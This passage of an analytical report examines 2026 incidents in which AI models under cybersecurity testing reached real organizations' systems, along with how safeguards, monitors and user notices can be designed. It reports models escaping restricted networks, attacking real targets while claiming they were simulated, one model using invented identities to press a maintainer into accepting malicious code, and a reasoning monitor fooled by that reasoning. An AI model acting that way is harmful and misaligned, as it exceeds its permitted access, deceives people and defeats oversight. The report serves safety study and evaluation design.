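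The comparison was cautious in that OpenAI did not give rival open-weight models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. But it may have underestimated gpt-oss too, because OpenAI's training data was limited and its test tools were simple. OpenAI also had an interest in the result because it was deciding whether to release its own model. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of risk even if each added only a little.

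In the study's simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. Less than a year later, models in similar exercises were reaching real companies.

### The incidents disclosed in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had got out of a restricted test network and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. To measure their maximum ability, OpenAI had run the test without its usual classifiers.

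This prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model gained access to a real organization's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had both believed the tests were offline, and the models had been told so in their instructions. The two organizations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

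Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In a separate case, UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers, according to its *Incident Report*. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

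| Tester | Models involved | Internet access | What the tester found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Restricted, but the models got around the limits | Access to Hugging Face's live systems |
| Anthropic, July report | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | On by mistake | Access to three organizations' systems, in six runs |
| Anthropic, September report | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | On by mistake | One more incident, in one run |
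| UK AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | On deliberately | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |

In Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500 was affected. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The Anthropic figure covers many models and tests, and probably includes many runs in which the model never reached the internet. The UK AISI figure comes from one difficult exercise, and its runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions that later agents found and used. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a Claude model would attack a real system in ordinary use.

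Readers could also easily get the circumstances wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that a misunderstanding had left the test environment connected and that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape".

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely took these statements at face value.

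By September, Anthropic had decided that this was a mistake. It showed each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

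UK AISI reached a similar view of its own case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

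These assessments concern why the models acted as they did, which is a separate question from whether the testers had false beliefs about the models beforehand.

### Whether earlier experience misled the testers

UK AISI's report comes closest to supporting the idea that it did. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend.

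Past experience therefore misled UK AISI, but probably not through masking. The institute describes switching off classifiers as standard in its cybersecurity tests, so its staff had presumably watched earlier models without them. Those models were weaker, and what the institute had learned from them was out of date. Alignment training, another safeguard, was still in place during the tests, and the testers seem to have relied on it too much.

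Anthropic had also been testing models without classifiers before the incidents. It had seen milder misbehaviour, but nothing in its pre-release audits indicated misbehaviour this severe. The company attributes this to never having tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no intended solution within its limits. Gaps in testing can hide faults, as safeguards can, but restoring or removing classifiers would not have closed this gap.

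Masking is a more plausible problem for people outside the companies. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. If so, someone who observed only Fable 5 could have seen no such incidents and had no hint of what the same underlying model might do as Mythos 5. OpenAI likewise reports that its product safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe.

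These findings show only that the safeguards could have hidden such behaviour. Three blocked incidents are also weak evidence about the catch rate, since a classifier that stops only half of such attacks would still stop all three one time in eight. Other safeguards did less well when Anthropic tested them on the same incidents. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three, and a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classed the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. A model might also have tried another route after a block, which can't be checked from old transcripts.

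UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, though classifiers may have been blocking it there. Nobody appears to have asked customers or regulators before July how they expected these models to behave without classifiers.

### Whether a false belief about isolation was enough

The evidence for this explanation is much stronger in Anthropic's four incidents. The company and its partner mistakenly thought the test machines had no internet access. They could have made this mistake without having any false beliefs about the models. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended.

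UK AISI's staff knew the network was open, so they did not make that error. They were wrong instead about what an agent would do with it. OpenAI restricted its test network as planned, but the restriction was weaker than the company had thought.

Isolation is itself a safeguard, and the testers depended on it more once they had removed the classifiers. Suppose a model would try to attack a real system in 20 of 1,000 runs, a classifier stops 90% of attempts, and isolation independently stops 99%:

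| Safeguards working | Attacks that reach a real system, per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Classifier and isolation | 0.02 |
| Isolation only | 0.2 |
| Classifier only | 2 |
| Neither | 20 |

A tester who switches off the classifier and wrongly believes the network is sealed expects 0.2 attacks and gets 20. That estimate is a hundred times too low even though the tester understands the model correctly. A tester who also mistook the model's behaviour with the classifier on for its behaviour without it would expect only 0.02 attacks, a thousand times too few. The published reports document the mistake about isolation but give no sign that the testers made the mistake about the model. An estimate that assumes isolation always works leaves out a possible cause of failure, just as the Therac-25's safety analysis left out programming errors.

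The belief about isolation doesn't explain why the January incident went unnoticed until August. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. UK AISI noticed its incident through general security monitoring on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within an hour.

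Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the lack of monitoring the one failure the cases had in common. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again*. Monitoring might not have prevented every action, but it would have given the testers a chance to discover during the first bad run whether they were wrong about the network or the model.

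### What an evaluation report must state

To apply a test result to a product, readers need to know how the tested system differed from the product. The 2026 incidents show that describing the intended setup is not enough, because Anthropic would have wrongly described its tests as offline.

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 |
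| Which safeguards were on, including trained refusals and any that users can't see | "Without safeguards" can mean without classifiers or helpful-only |
| How the testers scored refusals and fallbacks | A zero can mean that the model refused every question |
| What tools and network access the model had, and how the testers checked | The intended setup may differ from the real one |
| What the instructions allowed, and whether the task was solvable within those limits | Models may look for forbidden routes when no permitted one works |
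| How many runs there were, and how the testers searched them for misbehaviour | Anthropic's first search missed an incident |
| Which customers, if any, use the model in the same configuration | A result may describe a partner's product but not the public's |

When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of the permitted targets, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

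The report should also give results for the same tasks with the product's safeguards on. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 harmful tasks without its classifier and one with it. These figures show both how dangerous the model is and that the classifier prevents 95% of the harmful results. If the company later loosens the classifier so that it prevents only 80%, the product will complete four of the tasks. Readers can work this out from the two original figures and the new rate, provided the model itself hasn't changed. If they had only the product's old score, they would still expect it to complete one task.

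## Ways to withdraw a safeguard and keep people accurately informed

Most AI users will never read an evaluation report, but a developer that withdraws a safeguard can try to keep them attentive and informed in other ways. Several of these methods come from airport security and aviation psychology. Nobody appears to have tested them on people losing an AI safeguard, so their value for that purpose is an inference.

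### Planted test cases

People tend to miss things they rarely see, and airport screeners look at thousands of X-ray images and almost never see a bomb. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of 1% to 4% of real bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. The system records every hit and miss.

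In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who found more planted images also did better when the airport sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will catch.

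One reason is that planted threats can be too easy to find. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at a different angle from everything else in the tray. They estimated that removing this flaw would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Excluding uncluttered bags had a larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

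A developer could plant harmless copies of dangerous commands among a coding agent's approval prompts, as Anthropic did once per session with its hired testers. This would measure how often the user catches dangerous commands, which a clean record can't show. But Buser and colleagues needed about 100 tests per airport screener for a rough comparison, and more if the result had consequences for the individual. If 2.9% of prompts were planted, as at the airport, a programmer would have to answer about 3,400 prompts to see 100 planted ones.

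Planted cases can also improve detection of real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched cluttered displays for rare letters. In one experiment, adding displays with known targets raised detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. In another, students searched for both a T and an O, and planting only one of the letters did not improve detection of the other. If this applies to coding agents, planting commands that delete files would not help a programmer notice a command that leaks a password.

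Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help by making targets seem more common. In their first experiment, 10% of the real displays contained a target, and adding the planted ones raised the share to 25% of all displays. A programmer made more alert this way may also overestimate how often the agent does something dangerous. The developer could correct that by identifying each planted command afterwards and reporting the number of real dangerous commands separately.

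Such openness might not remove the benefit. Chen and Howe told participants that they had added some to make targets more common, and participants still became more willing to report one. They found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, so they were not clearly better than pairs of people checking the same images at judging whether a target was present. In one experiment, they took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without the added targets.

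### Periodic return to manual work

Another option is to give people the automated task back for a short time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation like the one in the gauge experiment. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges from the computer for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took them over, and the control groups never did.

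All the groups missed most of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Two groups then monitored the engine manually for a period. When the computer took over again, they caught significantly more failures than before. The experiment ended within 40 minutes of the manual period, so it didn't test whether the benefit would last for days.

In a later experiment, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) gave participants repeated five-minute manual periods. Participants detected more malfunctions during those periods, but the improvement did not continue once the automation resumed. The periods may have been too short, or participants may have got used to them. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect because it had only nine people in each condition.

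Reviews of the wider research are cautiously positive. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, found that shifting work between people and machines helped operators recognize automation failures, but noted that the research was limited. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies and estimated a modest benefit for safety, though the estimate is rough because the paper gives few details of individual results. Only two of the 35 studies tested how well people worked by hand afterwards. One found no difference from people who had used fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

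For a coding agent, manual periods could also let more harm through. In Anthropic's study, the miss rate was 11% for the classifier and 86% for testers. At those rates, if users reviewed 5% of commands by hand with the classifier off, the overall miss rate would rise from 11% to about 15%. The developer could avoid this by leaving the classifier on during manual periods and showing its verdict only after the user has decided.

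### Gradual withdrawal

Research on how people learn movements suggests another option, withdrawing the safeguard gradually. In a 1984 review, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter argued that frequent feedback improves performance during practice but that learners come to depend on it, so they do worse when it stops. Winstein and Schmidt (1990) compared people who got feedback on every attempt with people who got it less and less often. The two groups did about equally well during practice, but the group with fading feedback did better on a later test without feedback. However, a 2022 meta-analysis by McKay and colleagues did not find clear evidence that less frequent feedback generally helps.

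The analogy with AI is also loose, because these experiments measured skill at a movement, not beliefs about a machine. It fits best when a safeguard gives people information they could learn to work out for themselves, such as a warning that a command is dangerous. Users can't come to depend in this way on a hidden classifier, because it gives them no information.

Gradual withdrawal could also give users evidence about the underlying rate before all the protection is gone. In the earlier example of the coding agent with a 90% safeguard, the developer could turn the safeguard off in a growing share of sessions:

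| Sessions with the safeguard on | Harmful acts seen per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 5.5 |
| 25% | 7.75 |
| 0% | 10 |

Few users would learn much from this, because at the 50% stage about three-quarters of them would get through 50 sessions without seeing any harm. Meanwhile, the developer would be allowing harmful acts that it could have stopped. Partial protection may also mislead users, as partial warnings on headlines do, if users assume that the safeguard has checked every action.

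It would be safer to withdraw protection first from actions that users can undo, such as edits under version control, and last from those they can't. Users would then see the agent's mistakes while these were still easy to fix. But if the agent handles edits well and deletions badly, users could wrongly conclude that it handles deletions well too.

### Notices of what changed

A useful notice lists the actions the safeguard used to stop, gives the date of the change so users can give less weight to earlier experience, and explains what to check from now on. "The agent now deletes files without asking, so keep a backup" does most of this, while "We've made the agent faster" does not.

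People often skip long notices. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause in the terms of service requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment. Users may be more likely to read a one-sentence notice that appears when they are about to do something affected by the change.

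People can also read a notice without using it, as the crew of Air France 447 did with the message about lost protections. The warning that helped people in the skin lesion experiment demonstrated a specific weakness, so a notice may work better if it includes an example of a mistake the safeguard would have caught.

A developer could cheaply test whether users understood a notice about a withdrawn safeguard by asking a sample of them, a week after the change, whether the agent will ask before it deletes a folder. The main drawback of a precise notice is that attackers can read it too. A similar concern led Anthropic to hide its safeguard against AI development work.

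### Running the old safeguard silently

After withdrawing an automated safeguard, a developer can leave it running in the background to log what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. The log directly measures how much the safeguard would have blocked, which people would otherwise have to guess.

Suppose the silent safeguard flags nothing in 300 sessions. The true rate of flaggable acts could still be above zero, because a rare event may simply not have happened yet. If a session contains such an act with probability *p*, and sessions are independent, then:

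chance of no flags in *n* sessions = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, it is approximately:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If 300 sessions pass without a flag, the upper bound on the true rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 sessions would pass without a flag less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3 ÷ 0.001, or about 3,000 sessions without a flag. One confirmed flag in those 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

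The bound applies only to acts the safeguard can detect. If Claude Code's classifier, which skips edits to project files, ran silently for 3,000 sessions and the agent ruined a file in every one of them, the log would still be empty. When a safeguard detects a known share of harmful acts, the developer can divide the bound by that share:

| Share of harmful acts the safeguard detects | Upper bound on all harmful acts after 300 sessions without a flag |
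|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 0% | None |

The developer can't get the share in the first column from the log and has to measure it separately, for instance by planting harmful acts of different kinds and counting how many the safeguard flags.

False alarms also make an empty log unlikely. At the auto mode classifier's false alarm rate of 0.4%, 300 sessions of 50 actions each would produce about 60 false flags, which somebody would have to check. The bound also assumes that future sessions resemble past ones, so the count should restart whenever the developer changes the model or gives it new tools.

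Silent running has other drawbacks. The developer must pay to run the safeguard and must keep records of users' work, which some customers will refuse to allow. It may also have to explain why it recorded a serious harm that it could have prevented. Silent running also can't fully reproduce an approval step, because software can log when it would have asked for approval but not what the user would have answered.

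### What AI companies have tried

Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 show some use of notices and staged changes, but little of the rest.

| Measure | Use with AI products in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Anthropic's study with hired testers; no known use with ordinary users |
| Periodic return to manual work | Proposal; Claude Code brings back prompts after repeated blocks, not on a schedule |
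| Gradual withdrawal | Anthropic extended auto mode plan by plan and relaxed Fable's restrictions topic by topic |
| Notices of changes | In use for auto mode and for Fable's fallbacks |
| Silent running after withdrawal | Proposal; Anthropic has checked recorded incidents against its classifiers |

Anthropic's staged changes gave the company time to learn, but they did not withdraw the safeguard gradually for each user. A Claude Code user who had approved every command in one session could find auto mode on in the next. Anthropic has not published figures on how many people read or understood the notice about this change.

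### When tests and notices become routine

Any measure that users can see may lose its effect with repetition, as approval prompts did. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found a growing share of the planted images over four years. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or had learned to recognize the images, only about a tenth of which the airport had to replace each year. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

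Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see planted images of threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing was planted in it. They recommend frequent tests with real items as well as planted images. A programmer who has seen ten planted commands and no real ones could likewise mistake the next dangerous command for another test.

It is unclear how long the benefit of a single reminder lasts. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners detected threats better after viewing a set of bags that contained many, even when threats became rare again. But according to Chen and Howe, the effect of such a set wears off within a few dozen images. Frequent reminders would counter this, but people would also get used to them sooner.

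Developers could reserve notices for changes that remove protection, and announce improvements elsewhere. They should also be careful about reassuring users. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people became biased towards reporting nothing only when they got feedback on their answers. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Telling users after every session that the old safeguard would have flagged nothing might make them less watchful in the same way.

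Running a safeguard silently avoids wearing out users' attention but shifts that strain to the people who check its flags. They have to find a few real harms among many false alarms, as airport screeners do. The developer would need to plant known cases in their queue to find out how many real harms they miss.
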